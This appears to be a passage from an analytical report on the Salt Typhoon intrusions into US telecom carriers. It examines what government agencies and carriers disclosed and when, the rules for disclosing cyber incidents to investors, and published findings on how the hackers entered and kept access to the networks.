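The December guide was written for network engineers. Advice for the public came from the press call, where Greene told reporters that "encryption is your friend". Insurance Journal's *US Official Fighting Chinese Telecom Intrusions Urges More Encryption* (2024) reports that he also advised against plaintext messages, which anyone who intercepts them can read. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so a hacker inside the carrier's network sees only scrambled data. Ordinary calls and texts don't have this protection.

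The FBI official was more guarded, recommending phones that update automatically, logins that resist phishing, and "responsibly managed encryption". The bureau has historically opposed encryption that locks out police who have a warrant, as NBC Miami notes, while supporting kinds that let them in. His phrase seems to refer to the kinds it supports. However, intruders can also look for access built for police, and Salt Typhoon had just got into the police access systems that Congress had required carriers to build.

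The Insurance Journal article calls Greene's advice a stark break with earlier government messaging, noting that only a few years before, FBI director Christopher Wray had described strong encryption as an urgent problem. Greene played down the change and said he was repeating what CISA had already told people internally. Government staff therefore seem to have heard the advice first, though he didn't say how much earlier.

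The public heard this advice 69 days after the Journal's first story and 39 days after the first joint statement. It is hard to see what the delay protected. The advice is sound no matter who is eavesdropping, so giving it in October would have revealed nothing about what investigators had found. It could have protected the content of calls and texts that people kept sending through networks the hackers still occupied, though it would not have recovered any stolen call records.

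Later that month, CISA published more detailed phone-security advice for senior officials and others at high risk. According to The Record, Greene declined to tell reporters more about the investigation, and Congress was by then frustrated with both the carriers and the investigators.

### Sanctions, an appeal for tips and a much larger count

In both joint statements, the agencies linked the hackers to China but did not name a Chinese agency. The U.S. Treasury named the Ministry of State Security on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, when it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe and described the company's ties to the ministry. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks* called this the first formal attribution of the campaign. The article also says Yin Kecheng took part in the campaign, whereas the Treasury ties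 him to the hack of its own network.

The sanctions freeze any property the firm has in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with it. A contractor in Sichuan may have no such property, so the practical effect was probably small. The announcement still carries more legal weight than a press statement. The executive order behind it required the Treasury to find that the firm was responsible for, complicit in or engaged in hacking from abroad that was likely to result in, or had contributed to, a threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States.

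Three months later, on 24 April, the FBI published a notice asking the public for information on Salt Typhoon, "especially information about specific individuals behind the campaign", and pointing to a State Department reward of up to $10 million. The wording suggests that the bureau knew less about the people involved than about their employers. The notice gave a number for tips on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted app, less than five months after an FBI official had avoided recommending such encryption outright. It also listed only three earlier public statements by the government on Salt Typhoon: the two joint statements and the December guide.

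In August 2025, the FBI's Brett Leatherman gave the Washington Post the next figures, at least 200 American companies and victims in 80 countries. Whittaker (2025), in *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies*, notes that Leatherman named none of them. His figure was more than 20 times the White House's count of nine, but the campaign had not necessarily grown that much. The earlier count covered only telecom companies, and Defense One reported that the hackers appeared to have moved beyond standard communications networks. Leatherman's figure may also include breaches that took place before December and came to light afterwards.

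### Who heard from the FBI

The FBI contacted individuals privately, and some told reporters. In October 2024, the Trump and Harris campaigns and the office of Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, told NBC News that the FBI had informed them that the hackers had targeted them.

The best-known figure for notifications comes from the Post's November story, which reported that the FBI had identified and notified fewer than 150 victims, most of them in the Washington region. Writers often round this to "about 150", but it was an upper limit. The figure appears beside remarks by Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee chairman, and the story doesn't make clear whether he was the source. The FBI has not confirmed it, and on 3 December its official declined to say how many alerts the bureau had sent. Neuberger later estimated that the hackers had collected the calls or texts of probably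 fewer than 100 people, which is compatible with the Post's figure. The FBI may also have warned some people who were targeted but whom the hackers could not be shown to have listened to.

NBC News Clone's *Telecoms haven't notified most victims of Chinese phone data hacking campaign*, a reworded copy of an NBC News story, reports that the FBI official said in the December call that the bureau had notified everyone whose texts or audio it could prove the hackers had intercepted, or had notified their lawyers. This was hard to prove because the logs were so incomplete. The hackers could have recorded someone's calls without leaving a trace, so people in Washington politics who received no notification could not safely conclude that nobody had been listening.

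The same unnamed official announced the decision not to alert the much larger group of people whose call records the hackers stole. He regarded that as the carriers' job, saying it "would not typically fall to CISA or the FBI", a remark PhoneArena also quotes. He did not claim that secrecy required the decision or that the stolen records were harmless. No official has publicly explained the decision in more detail or named who made it.

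The FBI's position has a practical basis. The carriers already have their customers' names and addresses, while the FBI would have had to collect those details for more than a million people to warn them about a loss of privacy. Companies that lose customer data also usually notify the customers themselves. But the official said "typically," which leaves room for exceptions, and the FBI had already made one for people whose calls and texts the hackers had intercepted.

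The carriers had not contacted most of these people either. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees carriers' duties to customers after a breach, declined to comment. The FBI was right that carriers would normally notify their customers, but over a million people received no notice, and officials gave no sign that they had pressed the carriers to provide it.

Officials partially warned the public by saying that the stolen records came mostly from the Washington area. A senior White House official added that Chinese intelligence had obtained the records of many people it would be interested in, but that the government believed it had not obtained every American's. A lawyer or journalist in Washington could have taken this as a reason to assume their records had been stolen and warn confidential contacts, while someone with a sensitive job in Denver would have had much less basis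 for judging their own risk.

### Why officials said so little

Officials offered several explanations for their reticence, and some fit the dates better than others.

The earliest reason given for the silence, which the Journal reported on 5 October, was that disclosure could harm national security. This was a good reason over the summer, when an announcement could have prompted the hackers to hide, as they reportedly did after the Journal's first reports. But by 5 October those reports were out, and the intruders had every reason to assume that the FBI was looking for them. The government still waited another 20 days to confirm any intrusion.

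Secrecy about particular networks is easier to defend. A complete official list of breached carriers would have shown the hackers which of their intrusions investigators had detected. That could justify withholding the names of carriers the press had not identified, but the argument is much weaker for AT&T and Verizon, which the Journal had named in the same story.

Officials also pointed to how much they still didn't know. Greene told reporters on 3 December that he could not say with certainty whether the hackers were gone because "we still don't know the scope of what they're doing", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In the November statement, the agencies similarly said they expected their understanding to grow. The uncertainty was real, and the count of carriers rose within weeks. But the day after Greene spoke, the White House gave a figure, qualified with "at least". Incomplete knowledge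 also can't explain why the FBI refused to say how many alerts it had sent, since the bureau had sent them.

The gaps in the logs that Neuberger cited as an explanation on 27 December account for imprecise figures but not for the withheld names, because investigators knew which nine companies they had counted.

No official cited the approaching presidential election. The October statement appeared 11 days before the vote, and the much more specific November statement appeared 8 days after it. Officials investigating the hacking of both campaigns might well have worried about influencing the result, or about seeming to. The FBI official said in December that the bureau did not see the hack as an attempt to sway the election. Investigators could equally have learned more by mid-November, and there's no direct evidence that the election delayed disclosure.

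None of these reasons explains every omission. Operational secrecy best explains why officials said nothing before the press reports and left carriers unnamed, and uncertainty best explains why their figures were vague. Neither explains why the encryption advice came late or why officials refused to give the number of alerts.

### When officials did name targets

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced an effort to disrupt a different hacking group, which they said the Chinese government backed. They said the group had spent years attacking hundreds of American entities. ABC News' *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military* (2026) lists, among those they named, the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Departments of Justice, Energy, and Health and Human Services.

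The announcement makes it hard to argue that naming targets of Chinese hacking is always too dangerous. But disclosure was easier in this case. The FBI was announcing action against the hackers, so it had less reason to hide what it knew. "Targeted" also covers failed attempts, so the list doesn't prove that the group got into any particular agency. And all seven named bodies belong to the US government, which can decide for itself whether to disclose attacks on it. ABC's short report mentions hospitals in its headline but names none.

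The Treasury had made a similar distinction in its January 2025 sanctions announcement, which named its own Departmental Offices as the victim of one hack but described the victims of the other only as "multiple major U.S. telecommunication and internet service provider companies". This pattern suggests that officials were willing to name government victims but left companies to identify themselves. No official is on record giving this as the reason for withholding the carriers' names, but it fits the Salt Typhoon record better than any of the reasons they did give. If so, customers' chances of learning about a breach depended largely on the breached company.

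### What official statements can establish

The most credible official confirmations are the ones that embarrassed the government. The FBI relies on carriers' wiretap systems for its own investigations, so it had nothing to gain from inventing the claim that hackers copied data covered by court orders. The agencies also put their names to the November statement, so it is good evidence for the three kinds of harm it describes, even though readers can't see the underlying proof.

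Official reassurances are weaker evidence because they depended on what investigators had found so far. When Neuberger said officials did not believe that the hackers had compromised classified communications, investigators were still finding victims, and missing logs limited what they could detect. The officials may have been right, but the government also had an interest in limiting alarm. The phrase "a limited number of individuals" likewise described only the people investigators had identified at the time.

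A carrier's absence from an official count does not show that it wasn't breached. The ninth carrier was missing from the 4 December count because nobody had yet found or confirmed the intrusion, and its customers would have been wrong to feel safe. Each figure also applies only to its date and to whatever the speaker was counting, and officials rarely explained either.

The official statements also could not independently confirm one another, because the FBI supplied much of what the other agencies said. The bureau investigated the hack, used the compromised wiretap systems and decided which individuals to notify. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents, might have tested the FBI's account. It announced an inquiry into the intrusions in October 2024 but closed before it could report. CISA managed and funded the board, so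 it would not have been fully independent.

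## What the carriers told the public and their investors

Officials left the carriers to identify themselves, and most did so late or not at all. T-Mobile answered reporters on 15 November 2024, the day the Journal named it, and published its own account 12 days later. AT&T and Verizon did not acknowledge the attacks until 28 December, 84 days after the Journal named them. Lumen followed around the New Year.

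The carriers all used press statements or posts on their own websites. Item 1.05, the securities rule on material cyber incidents, was by then a year old, but it had no visible effect on what the public learned about Salt Typhoon. Earlier in 2024, the rule had led AT&T to publish a detailed report on a different theft of call records.

### T-Mobile in November 2024

T-Mobile's first statements were short, and reporters interpreted them in opposite ways. Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024) reports that on 16 November a spokesperson confirmed that the company was among those the Chinese hackers had breached. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile may have been hacked as part of monthslong campaign* (2024) reports in an update the next day that the company told the site it had no evidence of an intrusion. T-Mobile's quoted words don't settle whether it was breached.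 It said it had seen no "significant impacts" to its systems or data, which doesn't rule out minor ones, and had no evidence that anyone had taken customer information. In a longer statement to BleepingComputer, reproduced in a comment on the IEEE ComSoc page, T-Mobile added that other companies may have fared differently.

On 27 November, T-Mobile's chief security officer gave a fuller account in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024). Simon wrote that T-Mobile had detected attempts to infiltrate its systems "within the last few weeks", coming from the connected network of a wireline provider (one that runs fixed lines rather than mobile service). According to Simon, T-Mobile had cut that connection, could see no attackers in its systems, and had found no earlier attempts of the kind. Simon also said that the attackers had reached no sensitive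 customer data, including calls, voicemails and texts. Simon would not say who the attackers were, "whether Salt Typhoon or another similar group", but said that the company had passed its findings to the government.

Simon said he published the post to "clear up some misleading media reports" and to share what T-Mobile had seen with providers that might still be fighting the hackers. The post was also good publicity. He repeatedly contrasted T-Mobile with its rivals and devoted more than half of the text to the company's security spending and the advantages of its 5G network.

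Simon was more specific about how far the intruders had got in an interview with Bloomberg, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2024). He said engineers had spotted unauthorised users running commands on T-Mobile's network devices, apparently to learn how the network was laid out. Some of the commands matched those that investigators associate with Salt Typhoon. SecurityWeek noted a slight tension with his post, in which he declined to identify the attacker. The two positions are compatible, since similar commands do not establish who the attacker was. However, running commands on a router goes beyond an attempted intrusion.

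Early in December, T-Mobile's CSO told The Register that the company had stopped the attacks "within a single-digit number of days", according to Vumetric's *T-Mobile US CSO* (2024), a short summary of the interview. This implies that the attackers had access for some days.

T-Mobile did not name the wireline provider. The Record's *T-Mobile rebuffed breach attempts by hackers likely connected to China's Salt Typhoon* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company could not be certain what was happening inside the other network and would not reconnect until confident that the network was secure. T-Mobile's statement was the most open any carrier made that autumn, but the provider's customers could not tell from it that their provider was involved. In a letter to T-Mobile, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how and when the company had discovered the attack, and set a deadline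 of 10 December for its answer.

### The cable

In August 2026 T-Mobile gave Bloomberg a much more vivid account, which PhoneArena (2026) retells. Staff were already on alert because of a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 37 million customers. After learning about Salt Typhoon, they noticed that a router in a California data centre seemed to be communicating with another T-Mobile device. When they went to check it, they found it switched off. Simon had it removed, but a router without power could not have been sending anything, so the team kept looking.

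They traced the traffic to a router in Chicago that belonged to another provider. It had been set up to imitate the California machine so that the other T-Mobile device, in a data centre near the company's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington, would readily connect to it. Simon and his colleagues drove to the data centre and cut the device's cable with scissors. He could have disconnected it remotely, but said that sometimes the low-tech solution works best. The company now displays the cable at its headquarters. OODAloop, which reproduces the opening of the Bloomberg article, says this happened on a November night in 2024.

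Most of this agrees with what T-Mobile said at the time. In both accounts, the attack came through another provider's network, T-Mobile cut the connection, and the hackers failed to reach subscriber data or the core of the network. The disguised router is a new detail, and it helps explain why the intrusion was hard to notice.

The 2026 version differs from the 2024 post on how far the hackers got. PhoneArena reports that they got into some routing equipment at the edge of T-Mobile's network, where it meets other networks. Simon came close to saying so in his 2024 Bloomberg interview, but in the company's post he wrote only of attempts. The post was more widely quoted than the interview, and The Record wrote in its headline that T-Mobile had "rebuffed" the hackers. It would have been more accurate to say that they got into some outlying equipment and were stopped there.

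It is less clear how long the episode lasted. SC Media writes that the cable was cut after months of searching for suspicious activity, whereas Simon had spoken in 2024 of a matter of days. Both can be true if the months refer to the hunt and the days to the time between the hackers' arrival and removal. None of these accounts gives the date the hackers arrived or the exact night in November. Without the November date, outsiders cannot tell whether T-Mobile already knew about the edge equipment when it told PhoneArena on 17 November that it had no evidence of an intrusion.

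The 2026 accounts also attribute the attack to Salt Typhoon without the doubt that Simon expressed in 2024. T-Mobile may have learned more since then, but PhoneArena says that when the company later switched the router back on to study it in isolation, it was too late to learn anything about the attackers. Both versions rely on the same executive, who has since been promoted and has an incentive to tell the story favorably. Neither includes evidence from the unnamed provider.

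### AT&T and Verizon in December

On Friday 27 December, Neuberger told reporters that nine carriers had been breached. AT&T and Verizon issued statements the next day. Misra's Reuters report, *Chinese Salt Typhoon cyberespionage targets AT&T, Verizon but networks secure, carriers say*, calls these their first acknowledgement of the attacks. The timing suggests that the White House's count and the reporters' questions that followed it prompted the companies to speak, though neither gave a reason.

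Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024), a Bloomberg story, quotes AT&T as saying that it detected "no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time". The company said China had targeted "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest" and that, in the "relatively few instances" in which someone's information was affected, it had "complied with our notification obligations in cooperation with law enforcement".

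AT&T worded its statement carefully, and "at this time" covers only the day it was issued. The company also said that it was still "monitoring and remediating" its networks, so the repairs were unfinished. It didn't mention call records, although the FBI and CISA had confirmed their theft six weeks earlier. If "information" includes those records, "relatively few" is hard to reconcile with the estimate of more than a million affected people across the carriers, unless most of them were customers of other companies. If it doesn't, AT&T said nothing about the largest part of the breach. The reference to notification obligations also leaves open whether AT&T contacted every affected customer, since the law may not require that.

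Verizon made a similar statement that weekend. The Edge Malaysia (2024) quotes it as saying that the hackers had targeted "a small number of high-profile customers in government and politics". Its chief legal officer, Vandana Venkatesh, said that Verizon had contained the incident and had not detected the hackers "for some time". Insurance Journal's *AT&T, Verizon Say Networks Now Clear After Salt Typhoon Hack* (2024) adds that, according to Verizon, an independent cybersecurity firm, which it did not name, had confirmed this. Earlier that month the White House had said that no breached carrier had fully removed the hackers, but that does not establish whether the carriers' claims to have done so by the end of December were true.

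Verizon disclosed more in a longer statement that it posted online in January, which CRN covered in *Verizon Says It Has 'Contained The Cyber Incident'*. The company admitted that the hackers had also obtained "a small percentage" of other customers' mobile call and internet access records. It did not think that the hackers had targeted these customers, or that any financial information or Social Security numbers had been exposed. The statement probably dates from Friday 10 or 17 January, since the article mentions carriers that the Journal first named on 4 January and cites Jake Sullivan, who left office as national security adviser on the 20th.

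Verizon's statement acknowledged victims whom neither carrier had mentioned in December. The percentage it gave was small but could still represent many people. For a carrier with 100 million customers, records on 1 per cent of them would cover a million people. Verizon also gave a percentage of records rather than of customers, which makes the number of people harder to estimate. Its reassurance about bank details did not address the main risk, which is what call records reveal about a person's contacts. Verizon said it had notified everyone the hackers targeted, but it did not say the same of the customers whose records they took.

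### Lumen and the carriers named later

According to Security Affairs, Lumen told TechCrunch that it had ejected the hackers, that an independent forensic analysis had confirmed this, and that there was "no evidence that customer data was accessed". *Lumen Blocks Salt Typhoon Hacker Group from Its Network* (2025), a notice dated 3 January from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, drops the hedge and says Lumen confirmed that no customer data was accessed or leaked. When hackers erase logs, finding no evidence of theft is much weaker than establishing that none took place.

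The Journal named Charter, Consolidated and Windstream on 4 January. That month CRN listed them as reportedly affected, in an article that also quoted Verizon's admission. If any of the three has since acknowledged the intrusion, the acknowledgment attracted little notice. In 2026 SC Media added Viasat, a satellite company, to the list of major victims.

| Carrier | First named in the press | First public acknowledgement | What it claimed | Apparent prompt |
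|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | 15 November 2024 | 15 November 2024, with a full account on 27 November | No significant impact; later, attempts stopped before they reached customer data | The Journal's story |
| AT&T | 5 October 2024 | 28 December 2024 | No hackers detected now; a small number of people targeted | The White House's count of nine carriers |
| Verizon | 5 October 2024 | 28 December 2024, with a fuller statement in January 2025 | Incident contained; a few prominent customers targeted; later, some other customers' call records accessed | The White House's count |
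| Lumen | 5 October 2024 | By 3 January 2025 | Hackers ejected; no evidence of access to customer data | A request from TechCrunch, apparently |
| Charter, Consolidated, Windstream | 4 January 2025 | None widely reported | None | None |

The carriers that commented earliest tended to have the least to admit. T-Mobile said within hours that its customers' data was safe. AT&T and Verizon, whose wiretap systems the hackers had entered, took 12 weeks to comment publicly.

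### How Item 1.05 works

Listed companies in the United States use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular accounts. Item 1.05 of the form, which covers cyber incidents, took effect on 18 December 2023, according to *DOJ, FBI, and SEC Provide Guidance For Delay Requests* by the law firm K&L Gates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the rule for investors, and customers benefit only because the reports are public.

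A company that discovers a hack must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, but the rule sets no deadline in days.

The four business days a company has to report an incident start only when it judges the incident material. If a company discovers a hack on Monday 3 June and decides on Monday 24 June that it is material, its report is due on Friday 28 June, 25 days after the discovery. If it decides that the hack is not material, it does not have to report it to investors under Item 1.05, however serious the hack is for the country.

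The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing", according to the rule quoted in the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023). It must also cover the incident's effect, or likely effect, on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response, so the hackers' methods can stay secret even when the hack is public.

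The national-security delay requires the Attorney General to find that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial danger and to notify the SEC in writing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the initial delay can last up to 30 days. It can be extended by up to 30 more days and, in some circumstances, by another 60, for a maximum of 120 days.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a company that wants to delay disclosure must send its request to the FBI immediately after judging the incident material, and the FBI passes it to the Justice Department for a decision. If a government agency learns of an incident and believes that publicity would be dangerous, the guidelines advise it to consider contacting the company to coordinate a request. The government therefore has a lawful way to ask a company to delay disclosure.

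If the Attorney General decides during a delay that disclosure has become safe, the company must report within four business days of being told, according to SEC staff guidance summarised by Mondaq. Norton Rose Fulbright expected that most companies would be unable to get a delay in practice.

### AT&T's report of July 2024

AT&T was among the few companies that the Justice Department allowed to delay disclosing a breach. On 12 July 2024 it reported under Item 1.05 that thieves had copied call and text records from its workspace on another company's cloud platform. The records covered nearly all of its wireless customers, mostly for the six months from May to October 2022, but did not include the content of calls or texts. This theft was separate from Salt Typhoon, and it is the one that raised the FBI's fears for its confidential sources.

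| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since AT&T learned of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | AT&T learns that a hacker claims to have copied its call logs | 0 |
| 9 May | The Justice Department determines that a delay is warranted | 20 |
| 5 June | The department determines that a further delay is warranted | 47 |
| 12 July | AT&T files its Item 1.05 report | 84 |

AT&T did not say when it judged the theft material. A company has four business days after that judgement to file or obtain a delay. AT&T obtained its first delay on 9 May, so if it kept to the rule, it made the judgement no earlier than 3 May, about two weeks after it learned of the theft. If each delay lasted the full 30 days, the two ended on 8 June and 8 July. AT&T filed on 12 July, the fourth business day after 8 July.

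The FBI later said that it, the Justice Department and AT&T had worked together through both disclosure delays while sharing intelligence about the hackers. Their silence was coordinated, but it was also lawful, limited in time and later publicly acknowledged. Customers still waited 12 weeks to learn of a theft that affected nearly all of them.

The filing was much more informative than anything AT&T said about Salt Typhoon. It gave the dates when the company learned of the theft and when the thieves copied the data, the period the records covered, and the share of customers affected. In December, the company gave no dates or numbers for Salt Typhoon. AT&T took 84 days to disclose each breach, if Salt Typhoon is counted from the Journal's story of 5 October. The Salt Typhoon wait was longer if counted from the summer, when officials told some of the carriers.

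### Why Salt Typhoon produced no such report

Reuters called the 28 December statements by AT&T and Verizon their first acknowledgement of the intrusions. Item 1.05 reports are public, and journalists and investors watch for them, so the two companies almost certainly had not filed one about Salt Typhoon before that date. CRN's article on Verizon's longer January statement describes it as posted online and mentions no filing. Neither the Justice Department nor any carrier is known to have confirmed a disclosure delay for Salt Typhoon.

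The carriers may have judged the intrusion immaterial, in which case they had no filing to make or delay. Or they may have judged it material and obtained a delay that never became public.

The dates make a secret delay unlikely, though they don't rule it out. A delay only postpones a report. If a carrier had judged the hack material on 1 August 2024 and obtained the maximum 120 days from 7 August, the delay would have run out on 5 December and the report would have been due by 11 December. A delay that began in September could still have been running when AT&T acknowledged the attack on 28 December. But after that there was little left to protect, and a report should have followed in the new year that recorded the delay, as AT&T's July report did. A company could in principle have decided later that the hack was not material and dropped the report, but there is no sign that any carrier did.

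The simpler explanation is that the carriers judged the intrusion immaterial. That judgement is defensible, if uncomfortable, because a hack can be disastrous for American counterintelligence and still have little effect on a phone company's earnings. Investors care mainly about a company's profits, legal exposure and reputation. The hackers wanted information rather than money and didn't interrupt service, and most customers had no reason to leave because they couldn't find out that they were affected.

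AT&T's own July filing weakens this reasoning. The company filed under Item 1.05 even though it said the theft had not materially affected its operations and was not reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. It evidently accepted that an incident could matter to investors without hurting profits. Its lawyers could answer that that theft involved nearly every wireless customer, whereas Salt Typhoon reached fewer. They would find it harder to dismiss the access to wiretap systems, which threatened the company's relations with the government and invited new regulation. The FCC proposed new security duties for carriers within weeks. Outsiders cannot know how the companies weighed these points without seeing their internal assessments.

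Financial trade groups, meanwhile, have objected that Item 1.05 forces companies to disclose too much. In May 2025 a group of banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it. They argued, according to LexBlog, that public reports conflict directly with requirements to report incidents in confidence. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from manufacturers and from consumer and privacy groups. The associations tried again on 10 April 2026 with a letter asking the SEC to rescind or greatly narrow both Item 1.05 and the separate requirement to describe cyber risk in annual reports, according to Free Writings. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) also asks for matching changes to the forms that foreign companies use.

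The petitioners worry that companies will have to disclose an attack while it is still under way. Salt Typhoon is weak support for that worry, because AT&T and Verizon apparently made no early report under the rule, even though hackers were inside some of the country's largest carriers for months and the story was on front pages. The rule's weakness is that each company judges for itself, out of public view, whether an incident is material.

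### Whether the silence was coordinated

Several writers have described the silence as coordinated between the carriers and the government. "Coordinated" can mean that officials asked the companies to keep quiet, that the two sides agreed on what to say, or only that both happened to be quiet at the same time, and the evidence for each is different.

The best evidence that officials asked the carriers to stay quiet concerns the period before the first news reports. Officials told some of the carriers about the intrusions during the summer, and neither side disclosed them. The Journal reported in October that the hack had been kept quiet because disclosure could harm national security. The carriers had their own reasons for silence, but the FBI very likely asked for discretion while it was watching intruders who didn't know they had been found.

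There is also some direct evidence from November. T-Mobile confirmed to The Record that Simon had attended a White House meeting about the hacking and said that participants "were asked to keep the contents" confidential. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, also attended a closed-door session with officials, according to Fortune. But meetings about weaknesses in phone networks are normally confidential, and a promise not to repeat what was said in one is much narrower than a promise not to tell customers about a breach.

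Verizon's wording moved closer to the government's between December and January. In their November joint statement, the FBI and CISA referred to people "primarily involved in government or political activity". In December Verizon used its own phrase, about high-profile customers. In January it wrote that the hackers had targeted "a small number of individuals primarily involved in government or political activity". Somebody at Verizon had clearly read the official text, but a company lawyer might have borrowed it without consulting the FBI, because language the FBI had already approved was the safest available.

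Other evidence also makes a common script less likely. T-Mobile published its post about a week after the White House meeting, while the investigation was still running, and described how the hackers got in. No official is known to have objected, which would be surprising if the government wanted every carrier to stay silent. The government and the carriers also contradicted each other. On December 27 Neuberger would not say that any carrier had fully evicted the hackers, and a day later AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were clear. Her office did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the two companies' recovery. The tense relations that To Vima described are further evidence against a shared script.

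T-Mobile's freedom to speak doesn't show that AT&T and Verizon had the same freedom. T-Mobile had good news to share, and its wiretap systems were apparently untouched. AT&T and Verizon held evidence about the FBI's own surveillance, and the government might have asked more of them than of T-Mobile, though nobody has produced such a request.

The companies' later conduct is easier to explain by their own interests. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon were withholding security assessments by Mandiant that could support their claims. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that they were still refusing to hand these over in February 2026, more than a year after both had declared the matter closed, and that AT&T declined to comment. National security is an odd reason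 to keep documents from a Senate committee that can handle them in confidence. Fear of lawsuits and regulators is a more obvious one, since customers can use any detail a company admits in a complaint against it. The carriers also used phrases such as "no evidence", "at this time" and "notification obligations", which are the kind that lawyers write to limit what a company can later be held to.

Press reports in 2025 claimed that lawyers at some carriers had advised security staff not to look for the hackers. Such advice would have a legal rationale, because a company can't judge whether an undiscovered intrusion is material, and notification laws generally apply to breaches a company knows about. If the reports were accurate, some carriers were avoiding the knowledge that creates a duty to disclose, which is worse than keeping quiet about a known breach. But the claim is unconfirmed, and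 it would be unfair to attach it to any particular carrier.

The evidence suggests that the reasons for secrecy changed over time more than it suggests a single arrangement. During the summer of 2024, the government and the carriers probably kept the intrusions secret together, for reasons that would have justified a formal delay in disclosure if any carrier had asked for one. Those reasons weakened after the Journal's stories. The government then confirmed the breach without naming the carriers, and AT&T and Verizon did not identify themselves until the White House's count made their anonymity untenable. They needed no agreement to do this, because each could stay silent as long as the other did.

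## Technical findings, and whether the intruders were removed

In late December 2024, AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were clear, a day after the White House had declined to say that any carrier's was. To assess the companies' claims, outsiders have to rely on what government agencies and security researchers published about the hackers' methods between December 2024 and August 2025. Those publications describe fairly ordinary techniques, and the government's publications do not name any breached carrier.

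### How the hackers got in

Salt Typhoon exploited flaws in routers and firewalls (devices that filter the traffic entering a network) for which the makers had issued fixes that the owners hadn't installed. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, a guide for network engineers published on 3 December 2024, attributes the break-ins to existing weaknesses in the victims' systems and reports "no novel activity". In August 2025, the NSA and its partners published an advisory listing five known flaws that the hackers had exploited in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The oldest flaw had been public since 2018. The agencies had not seen the hackers use a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists.

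Cisco Talos, the company's security research team, reported in February 2025 that it had found only one case in which the hackers had probably exploited a Cisco flaw. In every other incident it had investigated, the hackers had logged in with valid credentials, though Talos did not know how they had first obtained all of them. Once inside, the hackers copied routers' configuration files, some of which contained poorly protected passwords. They also captured the traffic that routers exchange with the servers that check administrators' logins, and the passwords they collected could give them access to more equipment.

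Talos had found no evidence for reports that the hackers were using three other known Cisco flaws, but six months later the agencies listed two of the three as exploited. Talos based its finding only on the incidents it had investigated, while the agencies drew on many more. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since a stolen password reflects less badly on a manufacturer than a flaw in its product. But the agencies thanked Talos for contributing to the August advisory, so the later list probably reflects new evidence rather than a dispute.

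The administrator account that gave the hackers access to more than 100,000 routers reportedly lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough. In the December guide, CISA and its partners urge companies to require it for all accounts, including those that administer routers. They don't say whether any victim had failed to, so the guide doesn't confirm the press account. According to the NSA advisory, the hackers also routinely got into devices whose username and password were both the manufacturer's name.

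### How they stayed

Much of the hackers' activity inside the networks used functions that engineers rely on every day. They added their own addresses to routers' lists of permitted addresses, created new accounts and switched on extra ways to log in remotely. They also set routers to copy passing traffic and sent the copies out through private tunnels, which carriers also use legitimately. An engineer who saw one of these changes could easily mistake it for a colleague's work.

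The intruders hid their activity by deleting logs or turning logging off, and some of their methods made their connections appear to come from inside the network. Cisco Talos found that they had kept access to one network for more than three years.

Connections between companies gave the hackers another route. Carriers link their networks directly so that their customers can reach each other, and traffic from a partner attracts less suspicion than other traffic. Talos saw the hackers use a device at one telecom company to target a device at another, and believed that in several instances the first company was only a way to reach the second. The NSA advisory similarly warned that the hackers may attack equipment regardless of who owns it if it offers a path to a target. The 2024 attack on T-Mobile, which came through another provider's network, fits this pattern.

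A small provider could therefore be worth breaching even if it has no customers of interest to Chinese intelligence, and a carrier's customers depend on the security of companies they may never have heard of.

### What the documents were based on

| Document | Published | Days after the first press report | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening guide by CISA and partners | 3 December 2024 | 69 | Break-ins the agencies had identified, with contributions from Cisco and Google Cloud Security | Victims, dates, which flaws the hackers used, and how to recognise this group |
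| Cisco Talos post | 20 February 2025 | 148 | Incidents that Cisco's researchers investigated | Names and number of victims, and any internet addresses tied to the group |
| Joint advisory by the NSA and partners | 27 August 2025 | 336 | Government and industry investigations in several countries | Names and number of victims, and any account of the wiretap systems |

Engineers could use the December guide to secure a router, but it was little help in finding out whether these hackers were already inside. Carriers that had received the government's private hunting guide were better placed, but for everyone else the August advisory was the first detailed official help. It lists internet addresses that the hackers used between August 2021 and June 2025, describes their custom file-transfer programs and provides a long set of checks. The agencies published it within weeks of finishing the investigations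 behind it, which ran through July 2025 (CISA, 2025).

The delay can be defended on technical grounds, because hackers tend to abandon addresses and tools once defenders know about them. The agencies warned that some of the addresses on their list might already be out of use. But that argument doesn't apply to the advice on which router settings to inspect. Talos published much of that advice in February, apparently without harming the investigation, and the agencies could have published something similar in December.

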